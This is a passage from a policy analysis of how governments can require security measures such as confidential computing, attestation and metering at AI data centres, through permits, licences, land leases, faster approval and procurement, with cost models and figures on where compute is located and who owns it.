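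A permit condition can stay current by requiring data centres to follow the latest version of a standard. If the standard is private, this can create a legal problem, because the authority hands part of its power to whoever writes the standard. In *Protz* (2017), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down part of a workers' compensation law because it required doctors to use the "most recent edition" of a medical association's guide. The legislature had not seen the later editions and had set no limits on their content. A township's permit condition would have a similar weakness if it required compliance with the latest version of an industry consortium's specification.

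A public regulator that writes its own code doesn't have this problem. Singapore's regulator can issue codes of practice and change licence conditions, as MDDI's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) sets out. A licence could use those powers as follows, though this is again an example and not existing law.

> 1. The licensee shall follow the regulator's current code on accelerator security.
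> 2. The regulator may amend the code after consulting licensees for at least [eight] weeks, and shall publish its reasons and an estimate of the cost.
> 3. An amendment that changes only settings, software or records applies [90] days after publication. An amendment that needs new hardware applies only to accelerators that the licensee installs more than [18] months after publication.
> 4. The regulator may shorten these periods if attackers can already exploit the weakness that the amendment addresses.

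NVIDIA first offered confidential mode as a standard product on the H100, so an existing data hall full of older accelerators could meet a confidential computing requirement only by replacing them. Few governments would want to order that, and courts might object. If an operator replaces its machines evenly over six years, a rule for new installations will cover half of them after three years. A register and a hall meter don't depend on the type of chip, so a regulator can require both at existing sites much sooner.

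Planning conditions usually do not apply to existing sites. New South Wales has about 60 operating data centres and 19 proposals in its main planning pipeline, according to the state's guidelines, so a condition introduced today would miss most of the sites. Developers can sometimes avoid a new rule by applying early. The Pennsylvania city of Bethlehem banned data centres from one district in October 2026, but its planning commission later had to judge a proposed data centre there under the old rules because the plan predated the ban. According to Smith's *Bethlehem Planning Commission approves Route 22 data center plan 5-0*, the developers must respond in writing to every study that the new rules would require, but they do not have to meet the rules themselves.

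An English council has very little power to change a planning permission after granting it. It can modify a permission for building work only before the work is finished, and it may have to pay compensation. An operating licence avoids this problem if the statute lets the regulator change the conditions, as Singapore's does. Companies will reasonably want notice and time to adapt, and Singapore's ministry has promised existing data centres a transition period.

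Planning permission is still useful for things that are expensive to add later. While the building is being designed, a developer can easily include a separate power feed for each hall, a locked space for meters and a room for an inspector to work in. The authority could justify the power feeds and meters by the site's effect on the grid, as New South Wales does with its smart meters. It could leave everything about the accelerators to the licence.

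### Inspection, penalties and challenge

Local enforcement officers can measure noise and read a site plan, but few could check an attestation or notice an open debugging port. A permit condition could make the operator pay an independent assessor, but the council would then depend on a report it could not judge. Under the British bill, Ofcom could demand information, interview staff, and enter premises to examine the infrastructure. It would still need to hire people who understand accelerators, or borrow them from the National Cyber Security Centre.

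In the United States, an inspector generally needs a warrant to enter ordinary business premises without the owner's consent, as the Supreme Court held in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). A court can issue the warrant under a routine inspection programme without evidence of a particular breach. Industries with a long history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing, have less protection, but data centres probably aren't in this category. A statute that requires 48 hours' notice and lets the operator raise objections with a judge before the inspection would be legally safer than one that relies on surprise inspections.

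The penalties differ widely. A Pennsylvania municipality can seek up to $500 for each day that a zoning violation continues, plus court costs. That is at most $182,500 a year in fines, less than the price of a server with eight leading accelerators. The municipality can also seek a court order to stop the violation, which is a more serious penalty. Rajah & Tann's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* reports that the draft of Singapore's bill allowed fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of a company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. The draft also required licensed data centres to report on their compliance every year. As introduced, the British bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the more serious breaches, and the government also plans daily fines for continuing breaches.

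Large fines give operators a strong reason both to comply and to sue. In England, a developer can appeal against a planning condition to the planning inspectorate, and opponents of the project can ask a court to review the permission. In Pennsylvania, a developer can challenge the zoning law itself, because municipalities must allow for every lawful use somewhere. O'Neill has done this in Plymouth, arguing that the ordinance unfairly obstructs data centres, according to WHYY's *Plymouth Township, Conshohocken-area residents shout, boo, as hearing for data center begins*. Adding conditions about chips would give such a developer another argument.

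Challenges to a national rule are more likely to concern evidence and procedure. An operator could argue that confidential mode slows training too much for the protection it gives, so the regulator should publish its cost estimates. EU countries must also notify the Commission of draft technical rules for products and normally wait three months before adopting them. The EU Court of Justice held in *CIA Security* (1996) that national courts must refuse to apply a technical rule that a government failed to notify. An accelerator rule could therefore be unenforceable for lack of notification, even if it is justified on security grounds.

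## Offering land, power or faster approval in exchange

A government that can't or doesn't want to impose a security duty can bargain for one. It offers the developer something scarce, such as federal land, an early grid connection or a quick decision, in exchange for accepting the duty. A compulsory permit condition must serve the purpose of the law under which the permit is issued. A lease gives the government more freedom to set terms, because no company has a right to build on a military base and the government can refuse a tenant who rejects them.

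The government must be legally free to withhold whatever it offers. An English council can't trade planning permission for confidential computing, since the Supreme Court rejected a similar trade in *Wright*, the wind-turbine case. Ministers who allocate grid capacity or electricity discounts have more freedom, provided the statute behind the benefit lets them set conditions.

### The case for Special Compute Zones

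The most detailed American proposal came in early 2025 from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. It called for Special Compute Zones, where the federal government would help companies quickly build AI clusters of at least five gigawatts. The government would shorten environmental reviews and help finance power plants. It would also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence-related orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers delivered sooner. In return, the companies would have to protect the clusters against the most capable state-backed hackers.

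IFP bases its argument on a market failure, in which each company spends less on security than the public interest requires. A company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the loss, and the public bears the rest, because a hostile state can run a stolen model for far less than it cost to train. Strong security also takes money and time, so a company that invests in it may fall behind competitors that don't. If the government offers a benefit worth more than the security costs, a company that accepts the duties can gain on its rivals.

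The same argument would support a law that bound every developer. No company would then lose ground to a domestic rival by complying, and the government wouldn't have to give anything away. The practical advantages of a bargain are that a president can start one with existing powers and that companies that gain from it have less reason to sue or build abroad. There are precedents too. IFP notes that federal smart-grid grants in 2009 required cybersecurity plans, and that the Commerce Department can recover semiconductor subsidies from companies that break the attached security conditions.

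IFP mostly wants companies to follow existing standards. It lists seven standards and schemes, including FIPS 140-3, the high-impact level of FedRAMP and the top level of CMMC, but acknowledges that together they would not fully protect a data centre from the most sophisticated attackers. It lists cluster-wide confidential computing and protection from physical attack as research goals for the national laboratories and defence research agencies.

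The research goal still makes sense for large training runs, but an official copying the list today should add confidential mode for work that fits on a single server.

### Executive Order 14141 and its revocation

President Biden had tried a version of this bargain just before leaving office. Executive Order 14141 of January 14, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for at least three sites each. Private companies would lease the land and build data centres capable of training state-of-the-art models. Agencies would try to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025.

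Under section 4(h)(iv), the leases or contracts were to require companies to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, from the building to the model weights. NIST and its AI Safety Institute would choose from the available standards. Section 4(i) gave the Secretary of Defense a year to issue regulations with "heightened safeguards" for computing equipment on the department's sites. The regulations had to include FedRAMP's high-impact standards and penalties, and the Secretary had to review them every year. The Energy Department would impose substantively the same rules on its own sites as far as the law allowed.

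Section 4(h)(v) of the order also required companies that owned or operated the data centres to sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute on research and evaluation of the models developed, run or stored there. Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do as well. An operator that rents out machines can't hand over a tenant's model for evaluation, especially if confidential computing keeps the operator from reading it, so a drafter who reuses the evaluation term should make the operator pass the duty on to its tenants.

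None of these terms was certain to appear in a lease. Under the order, the two Secretaries had to include them only "as appropriate" and as far as their legal authority and the national or public interest allowed, so they could drop a term that developers disliked. Developers also had to pay fair market value for the land, cover the agencies' costs, and supply enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. IFP thought that the clean-power rule would put American sites at a disadvantage and that the initial security requirements were too weak.

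President Trump revoked the whole order on July 23, 2025, about six months before the hardware regulations were due. His replacement, Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), still offers federal land and faster environmental reviews, and adds loans, grants and tax incentives for qualifying projects. It drops the clean-power rule, the evaluation agreement and the security standards. Military leases remain "subject to security and force protection considerations", but the order sets no requirements for the computing inside the data centres. Developers therefore got most of the help that IFP had recommended, without the security commitments they were supposed to make in return.

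### What the later federal leases ask for

The Energy Department then solicited proposals for four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, South Carolina and Kentucky. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it issued the solicitations between September 9 and October 31, 2025. By then Order 14141 had been revoked, so it never shaped a lease at these sites.

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It requires each bidder to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks. The department expects to refine the plan with the winning company, based on existing standards, and to keep reviewing security for the life of the lease. It can demand further measures if it finds a new risk, and it can end the lease if the company cannot sufficiently reduce a significant risk.

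These provisions don't name any hardware feature, but an official could write attestation into the final plan during the negotiations. Bidders have little reason to volunteer it. The security plan is one of 17 elements of the project plan, which is one of the two least important selection factors. The most important are the government's earnings from the lease and the bidder's ability to finance the project. A poor security plan would probably lower a bidder's ranking only slightly, although the department can eliminate a bidder over a serious risk that it can't resolve.

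The rules on foreign influence are much more specific. The bidder must be an American company under majority American ownership and control. It must report changes in its foreign connections within 15 business days, and give notice if a company from a country of concern will have physical or remote access to the project's equipment. An American operator could meet all these requirements with confidential mode off on every accelerator. The department also states that the lease is a property transaction, not a purchase, so the federal purchasing rules, and any hardware clause that Congress or an agency adds to them, would not apply automatically.

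The armed forces are making similar offers. In October 2025 the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on five bases for private AI data centres. Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers on its bases* (2025) reported that the offer was raising questions about security and land use. Each project must cost at least $500 million and need at least 100 megawatts, according to Inside Defense's *Air Force planning to lease land at bases for commercial AI data centers*. The Department of the Air Force's notice cites a statute that requires rent of at least fair market value and lets the Secretary set terms that promote national defence or the public interest. This is probably enough authority to require attestation.

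Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that data centres on the base will mainly serve commercial customers and that the Air Force does not promise to use them. Section 1513 of the defence act covers companies that store or host AI for the Pentagon, so it would not apply to a lessee that served only private customers. If the Air Force wants such a lessee to protect its customers' model weights, it has to write that duty into the lease.

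### Europe, Britain and Australia

The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* adapts the idea for the European Union. Permits for a European data centre often take more than 48 months. Within a zone, authorities would have 180 days to decide, and the developer could then start building unless a regulator had objected. Governments would do most of the environmental assessment beforehand and favour old industrial land, such as the sites of closed coal plants that already have large grid connections.

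Security duties would come in three tiers. Ordinary commercial work would need standard cybersecurity. Training a large foundation model would need extra safeguards, such as penetration testing and a zero-trust network, which keeps checking users and devices even after they have gained access. Only the most critical public uses, such as those in cybersecurity or health, would need hardware-based security and staff vetted by intelligence agencies.

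The Centre justifies the middle tier partly by the risk that someone will steal a model worth billions, yet this tier would let the operator's administrators read the weights in memory. The Centre's reason for allowing this is that each higher tier costs more. Confidential mode slows inference less than training, so a drafter could start by requiring it for inference in the middle tier.

Britain already offers developers some of these benefits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) promises developers in designated zones priority for grid capacity, and estimates that the whole package could bring power up to five years sooner. From April 2027 the government plans to cut electricity costs by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and by smaller amounts in northern England. A 500-megawatt site could save up to £80 million a year. English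 councils would keep all the growth in business rates from their zones for 25 years, perhaps £5 million to £10 million a year per site, which gives them a reason to approve data centres.

None of these benefits depends on how a developer protects its accelerators. Processing data in Britain doesn't stop a data centre operator's staff from reading it, though the department argues that Britain needs domestic data centres to protect sensitive data. Ministers choose the zones, so they could make confidential computing a selection criterion.

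Australia offers priority more openly. In March 2026 the federal government published its expectations of data-centre and AI infrastructure developers, covering the national interest, energy, water, jobs and local research. Proposals that meet these expectations get priority in federal assessments, but developers that ignore them can still apply. The expectations do not require confidential computing or attestation.

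Shortly afterwards, Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the Australian government, agreeing to share information about its models' abilities and risks with the country's AI Safety Institute and to take part in joint evaluations. These commitments resemble the evaluation agreement in Order 14141, but they are voluntary, whereas an American lessee would have risked losing its site by refusing.

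| Offer | Security terms | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| IFP's zones | Existing standards, with research on cluster-scale confidential computing | None, as a proposal |
| Order 14141 | Security standards, model evaluation, later hardware rules | Would have bound companies through their leases, but is revoked |
| Oak Ridge lease | Negotiated security plan, limits on foreign influence | Binds the company that signs |
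| Centre for Future Generations' zones | Three tiers, with hardware security only in the highest | None, as a proposal |
| AI Growth Zones | None attached to the benefits | Ministers could use security to decide priority |
| Australia's expectations | No specific hardware feature | Influence priority only |
| Anthropic's memorandum | Information sharing and joint evaluations | Voluntary |

### How much sooner approval has to come

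A developer will accept a security duty if the time it gains is worth more than the capacity it loses. Suppose it has already ordered its accelerators, and they will be obsolete on a fixed date. With the bargain, the site opens early and runs for *T* months, but the security requirement takes a share *o* of its capacity. Without the bargain, the site opens *D* months later and runs at full capacity for the remaining *T* − *D* months. If every month of full capacity has the same value, the bargain pays when

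(1 − *o*)*T* ≥ *T* − *D*, which simplifies to *D* ≥ *oT*.

A requirement that reduces capacity by 5% over a chip life of 48 months is therefore worth accepting if approval comes at least 2.4 months sooner. Over 15 years, approval would have to come at least nine months sooner. The table adds three cases based on the tests by Asad and Grunseid. A training step that takes 13% longer reduces the work done each month by 11.5%, and one that takes 24% longer reduces it by 19%.

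| Capacity lost | Example | Months needed over 48 months | Months needed over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Well-tuned inference | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 5% | Illustration | 2.4 | 9 |
| 11.5% | Training in a common number format | 5.5 | 21 |
| 19% | Training in a more compact format | 9.3 | 35 |

The right column depends on how long the duty lasts. IFP assumes accelerators last about four years, so a 15-year duty attached to the site covers three or four generations, while the developer gains from opening early only once.

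The promised time savings would each outweigh even the most expensive case in the table. Cutting a European permit from 48 months to six would save 42, and the British package might save as many as 60. But these are best cases, and some developers have other ways to save time. The Centre for Future Generations notes that xAI got its Colossus data centre running in about four months, partly by taking over a disused factory that already had most of its permits, so a fast-track permit would have been worth very little to xAI.

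The formula also leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- **Fixed costs.** Guards, staff vetting and an independent verifier cost money however fast the chips run. If they cost as much as one month of the site's output, approval must come one month sooner still.
- **Discounting.** The developer gains time at the start and loses capacity over many years. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, the nine months in the 15-year example fall to about five.
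- **Growth in demand.** If computing becomes more valuable each year, the capacity lost later is worth more, so the developer needs a larger head start. If newer chips make its machines less valuable, it needs a smaller one.
- **Hardware not yet bought.** A developer that hasn't ordered its accelerators can wait and buy them later, so a delay postpones their useful life without shortening it. At the same 10% discount rate, a 5% loss of capacity is then worth a delay of about six and a half months, however long the chips last. The delay may also let it buy better chips.

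Cheap electricity is a weaker offer than faster approval. IFP estimated that building a data centre with NVIDIA H100s costs about $45,000 per accelerator, or $11,250 a year over four years, while the electricity costs about $550 a year. Losing 5% of capacity therefore costs roughly as much as the electricity. On the same figures, Britain's largest discount would save less than $200 a year per accelerator, enough to offset a capacity loss of under 2%. The saving would be somewhat larger if IFP had counted the power that the rest of the server uses.

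### Where the bargain fails

A voluntary exchange reaches only companies that want what the government is offering. Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee was one of five bases in the Air Force's offer, but the companies in the selection process indicated that they would not submit proposals for it, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. This shows that federal land alone may not be attractive enough for companies to accept any duties in exchange. It isn't evidence that security terms put them off, because Miller doesn't give their reasons.

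Other military land has attracted developers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* reports that the Army chose two companies in March 2026 for exclusive negotiations over about 2,600 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. An official should therefore find out what each site is worth to developers before deciding how much security to ask for in return.

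Existing data centres gain nothing from a faster building permit, and the developers that care least about security have the most reason to stay outside a zone. This weakens IFP's answer to the market failure, because a thief who wants a leading model can target the least protected of several companies with similar models. Good security at three of them may achieve little if a fourth declines the offer.

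If another authority also offers speed without conditions, the developer will compare the two offers with each other rather than with the ordinary process. Suppose a permit normally takes 48 months, a secure zone offers 12, and a neighbouring site with no security duties offers 14. The zone is 36 months faster than the ordinary process but only two months faster than the neighbouring site, which is less than the 2.4 months needed to offset a 5% loss over a chip's life. Order 14318 makes this a problem within the United States, since a state that attached strict conditions to its own land would be competing with federal sites that have few. The same problem arises when host countries compete.

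A new government can also withdraw the terms, as one did with Order 14141 after 190 days. A signed lease is harder to undo, and the Air Force is offering leases of up to 50 years, so a government that wants its security terms to survive should get them into contracts quickly. Even then, a later administration could agree with the company to drop a term, or could choose not to enforce it, unless a statute limited waivers.

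Enforcement is hardest after the company has received its benefit. Once a developer has its permit and grid connection, the government has few penalties left except closing the site, and few officials would close a data centre worth billions over a failed attestation. The government also cannot test attestation when it grants the permit, because the accelerators may not arrive for another year or two. It should therefore release the benefits in stages. A hypothetical agreement for a zone with reserved power and an electricity discount could read as follows:

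> (1) When the developer signs the security terms, the government shall reserve [200] megawatts of grid capacity for it. (2) The developer may use more than [half] of this capacity only after an independent verifier confirms that the accelerators already installed pass attestation. (3) The electricity discount shall not apply in any month in which the verifier reports a failure that the developer has not corrected within [seven] days. (4) The developer may not end its security duties within the first [ten] years by giving up the discount. (5) If the government withdraws the reserved capacity or the discount for any reason other than a breach, the duties under this agreement end [12] months later.

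Paragraph 4 stops a developer from taking the early connection and then leaving the scheme. Paragraph 5 protects the developer from losing the benefit while still being bound by the duties. The British government, for example, plans to review its electricity discount in 2030. Without that protection, a company that expected to lose the discount would ask for a much larger benefit at the start.

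## How far buying and hosting compel suppliers to comply

A supplier can refuse a confidential-computing clause and lose the contract, while a data-centre operator can avoid a monitoring requirement by building elsewhere. Before announcing either rule, officials can estimate how likely companies are to refuse, using the same figures the companies would use to decide.

### What the contract is worth to the supplier

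Adding a feature costs the supplier a fixed amount, *F*, for engineering, testing and certification. If the contract brings in revenue *R*, and a share *m* of that is profit before subtracting *F*, the supplier makes money by agreeing when *mR* > *F*.

A supplier with a 50% margin would make £125 million from a £250 million government contract for AI computing. If it spent £10 million configuring existing machines for confidential mode and certifying them, it would still make £115 million. But if it had to design a new chip with a tamper-resistant operation counter, at an assumed cost of £500 million, it would lose £375 million. It would need £1 billion of such purchases to recover the design cost. A modest buyer can get suppliers to switch on features that already exist, but can rarely get them to develop new ones.

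The British government has planned a purchase of this size. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* (2025), a notice to potential suppliers, describes up to £250 million, including value-added tax, of cloud computing for researchers over up to four years. Without the tax, the contract is worth about £214 million, and the profit at a 50% margin falls to £107 million. The government asks for usage monitoring and active security management, but the notice does not mention confidential computing, whose cost the profit would easily have covered.

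This test overstates the buyer's power when computing is scarce, because the supplier can rent the same accelerators to someone else. If another customer would give it a 45% margin, refusing the government costs it only 5% of £250 million, or £12.5 million, so the £10 million feature is barely worth providing. Officials should therefore ask how full the suppliers' data centres are as well as how large the contract is.

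A bidder may also have to pay for certification before it knows whether it has won. With three equally strong bidders for a £50 million contract, each has an expected profit of about £8 million, so none would spend £10 million on certification to enter. The buyer can avoid this by asking for the certificate before delivery instead of before the bid.

Buyers are even less able to secure a new chip than the test suggests, because most of them pay a cloud company, and only part of that money goes to the chip maker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, notes that NVIDIA has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Five American technology companies will probably invest more than $700 billion of capital in 2026, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026) by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Much of that is for AI. In an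 average year, the British contract would be worth roughly a ten-thousandth of that $700 billion.

A supplier that agrees to provide a feature must decide whether to add it to everything it sells or keep a special version for one customer. A special version needs its own testing, updates and support. Suppose these cost £5 million a year, and the supplier's other customers spend £2 billion a year. If the feature slows those customers' machines by 1%, they lose work worth about £20 million, so the supplier will probably keep two versions. If the slowdown is 0.1%, they lose £2 million, and a single version is cheaper.

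Chip makers largely avoid this choice with confidential mode, because they can build the circuits into every chip and let each customer decide whether to use them. A government can therefore get confidential mode easily, but its purchase changes nothing for customers who leave the mode off.

Similarly, buyers can choose where inference runs, but only from the options on sale. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that four vendors already sell inference confined to a chosen jurisdiction. Anthropic's own setting for its Claude models offered only the United States or the whole world, so a British ministry that wanted inference run in Britain would have to look for a cloud company's regional service.

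### What leaving would cost the operator

An operator weighs the cost of compliance against the extra cost of using its next-best site. That site may take longer to open, have more expensive power or be farther from users. Data-residency laws, which require certain data to stay in a country, may also prevent some customers from using it.

The table compares two activities that an operator might move abroad. The percentages are increases in the cost of a given amount of work. The costs of complying come from Asad and Grunseid's tests, and the other figures are assumptions.

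| | Training a large model | Running a model for local hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying here | 13% | 3% |
| More expensive power and finance elsewhere | 3% | 3% |
| Two months' longer wait elsewhere | 4% | 4% |
| Distance from users | No effect | Slower replies |
| Data-residency law | No effect | The hospitals cannot follow |
| Cheaper choice | Leave | Stay |

The wait costs about 4% because the operator loses two of its accelerators' 48 useful months. If the other site took five months longer to open, the operator would save money by staying for training too.

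Training is easier to move than inference because no user is waiting for a reply. The developer can train wherever it finds power and bring back only the finished weights. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that leading models have to be trained at a single site, because the accelerators exchange data so often that a one-millisecond limit on the round trip would confine a cluster to a radius of about 50 kilometres. That is too strict as a general rule, since start-ups have trained smaller models over ordinary internet connections. Even when a run does need a single site, the developer can choose where that site is.

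Inference can also run in many places, and distance alone is a weak reason to keep it local. A signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel through optical fibre from London to Virginia and back. That delay could matter for a robot, but hardly for someone who waits several seconds for a written answer. Data residency laws and customers' contracts are stronger reasons to keep inference local. Training is harder to regulate because it is the most expensive to protect and the easiest to move.

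The cost of producing AI computing varies less between countries than electricity prices would suggest. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in AI computing among 85 countries. Hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost and sells at a world price, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20%. A duty that adds 13% to the cost of training could therefore remove most of a cheap location's advantage.

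The cheapest locations do not attract the most investment. Kyrgyzstan has the lowest costs in Lokshin's model but only 5 megawatts of installed capacity, while Malaysia, India and Brazil, which rank in the middle on cost, receive the most investment among developing economies. Lokshin attributes this to trust, stable regulation and access to finance. A company that pays ten percentage points more for capital spends an extra $0.29 per accelerator-hour, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers.

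A host should therefore worry about investors' reaction to the rule as well as the cost of compliance. If the rule unsettled lenders enough to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point, it would add, by simple proportion, about three cents an hour, or about 40% of that electricity difference. Publishing the rule early, with fixed transition periods, may save operators more than weakening it would.

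A confidential-computing requirement could even help a host that foreign customers distrust. If those customers can check that the operator cannot read their data, they have one less reason to go elsewhere. They would still worry that the host government might shut the site down, which attestation cannot prevent.

A host has more leverage over an operator once the data centre is built, because leaving then costs the operator more, but it has less than it would over a mine. Most of the operator's money is in accelerators, which it can ship out if export rules allow, or replace at another site when they wear out. A host that tightens the rules after construction could therefore keep the building but lose the next generation of chips.

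### Where AI computing is, and who owns it

Hosting gives a government real leverage only if the country has material compute, meaning enough AI computing capacity in its jurisdiction that operators would accept significant burdens to keep using it. Whether capacity is material depends on how hard it would be to replace, not on its share of the world total, so even a small share can qualify if its users cannot find similar capacity elsewhere.

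The best recent estimates, based on customs records and domestic production data, place 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60% to 63% in the years 2022 to 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures as relayed by Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. In an older count of large clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI similarly found about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15% in China. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had only marginal shares.

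Customs records miss chips that leave a country without a proper declaration. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Some of the computing that Malaysia seems to host may therefore be in China.

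Epoch also tracks individual sites with satellite images and permits. This gives firmer locations, but by September 2026 it covered only 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Counts of data centres can't replace this tracking because they don't show how much AI computing a country has. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* cites Stanford figures of 523 data centres in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, although China has far more AI computing.

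Ownership is nearly as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It drew on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and added up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents based on peak speed, which does not fully reflect performance in practice.

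Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that these estimates show who owns the chips but not who uses them, so they count computing that Anthropic or OpenAI rents as the cloud company's. It adds that they don't show where the chips are, omit smuggled chips, and put a significant minority of the total into an "other" category.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) measures how much AI computing is on a country's territory, and which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the accelerators. It covers nine public cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, had accelerators. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware suitable for training.

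This survey counts each region once, whether it holds a thousand accelerators or a hundred thousand, and leaves out AI developers' private clusters. It is therefore useful for finding out whether a country has any AI cloud to regulate, but it can't show whether operators would accept the cost of complying rather than leave.

Neither research group reports what share of AI computing governments buy. If five companies own 71%, governments can own only part of the remaining 29%, which also includes the shares of Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies and everyone else. But governments also rent computing from those five companies, and the ownership figures count the rented machines as the companies' own. An official who needs a figure will have to calculate it from the government's own contracts, counting only the part spent on AI.

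### The United States, mid-sized hosts and countries that rent

The United States clearly has a significant amount of compute. According to Epoch's figures, all countries other than the United States and China together received about 18% of new capacity since 2022. They would have to double their capacity to absorb a quarter of the American total. A national duty to meter large data centres or use confidential mode would therefore be very hard to escape by moving abroad.

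Congress can compel operators to comply by setting conditions on data centres, but a single American state cannot, because an operator can move to another state without leaving the country. The federal government has less leverage as a buyer than as a host, because the largest cloud companies have so many commercial customers that a federal contract changes what they build only if it is large or affects their other business.

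For smaller countries, Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make a useful distinction between activity on a country's territory and activity by companies based there. The report records nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss companies and one on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of connection alone gives a government control. For a permit condition, territory matters most, but a foreign owner usually finds it easier to expand elsewhere.

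The United Kingdom could probably require confidential mode for inference that serves hospitals, banks or public bodies, since those customers will not move abroad and the cost is small. It could also require a register and a power meter at most large sites, because neither slows the accelerators. It has less power over developers choosing where to train a new model, so it would probably have to offer a benefit, such as faster approval, in return for any expensive requirement on training.

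Malaysia's position is less secure, because much of the demand comes from companies that cannot freely buy the same chips at home. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, citing Deutsche Welle, reports that 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centres are in Johor state, that Alibaba Cloud has six data centres in the country, and that TikTok's parent company also uses capacity there. These companies have few alternatives, so they might accept a fairly expensive requirement.

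The US licensing rule of November 2026 could remove Chinese tenants from Malaysian data centres. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it applies to data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Advanced chips sent to Malaysia also need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments. Malaysia may host a significant amount of compute for Chinese tenants today, but could host much less if Washington enforces the rule.

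The rule also gives those tenants a reason to avoid monitoring, because a meter's readings might help the United States find computing that it wants to restrict. Meters are cheap, but some tenants would pay a good deal to avoid that exposure, so an estimate that counted only the meter's price would badly understate the risk that they leave. American operators may instead welcome a register, because it could help them show that they comply.

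Most countries host almost no AI computing, so they have only their purchases to bargain with. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reports that only 32 countries have data centres for advanced AI development and more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

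A ministry in such a country can still use confidential computing, because it can keep its verifier and decryption keys at home while the accelerators run abroad. But it needs an agreement with the operator or the host government to send an inspector into a foreign data centre or put a meter there.

A government has little bargaining power if it buys through a standard subscription. Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, argues that customers usually cannot enforce the conditions of access and have little room to negotiate. He proposes government-backed framework agreements with the large developers, with guarantees that cover both public bodies and private companies. Such an agreement could require attestation, and every hospital or bank that bought through it would benefit without having to negotiate the requirement itself.

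### Whether one market's rules spread

Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It requires a large market, a regulator able and willing to set strict rules, and regulatory targets that cannot easily leave. Companies must also find it impractical to make a separate version for the regulated market.

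A purchasing or hosting rule for accelerators meets the last two conditions poorly. Companies can build a training cluster outside the European Union, whereas the EU's consumers will stay where they are. Companies can also use confidential mode in one data centre and not in another. A European rule could therefore succeed fully in Europe without affecting a data centre in Texas.

In one recent case, a rule did spread to all of a company's customers because the company could not separate them. In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A national rule can thus lead a company to withdraw a product worldwide, which a drafter hoping to spread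 good security would not want.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) reports that several American companies delayed product releases in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. But in April 2025 Microsoft promised to respect European law and build public and sovereign data centres there. This suggests that a large market can win compliance, but Microsoft offered Europe separate arrangements and did not say it would run its other data centres the same way.

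Other suppliers have built special products for governments. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI) surveyed "sovereignty" services from NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which offer more domestic control over computing, data and models. A special version should be enough for a government that mainly wants to protect its own records, but one that wants to reduce theft of model weights worldwide needs the general product to change.

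The features most likely to spread to other customers are those that have no downside for them. One candidate is the common format for attestation reports that the Confidential Computing Consortium has proposed. It would not slow anyone's accelerators, and a chip maker that supported it for Europe would save little by withholding it from other buyers. An accelerator enclosure might also spread, because makers would rather build one design than two, but someone would first have to pay for it.

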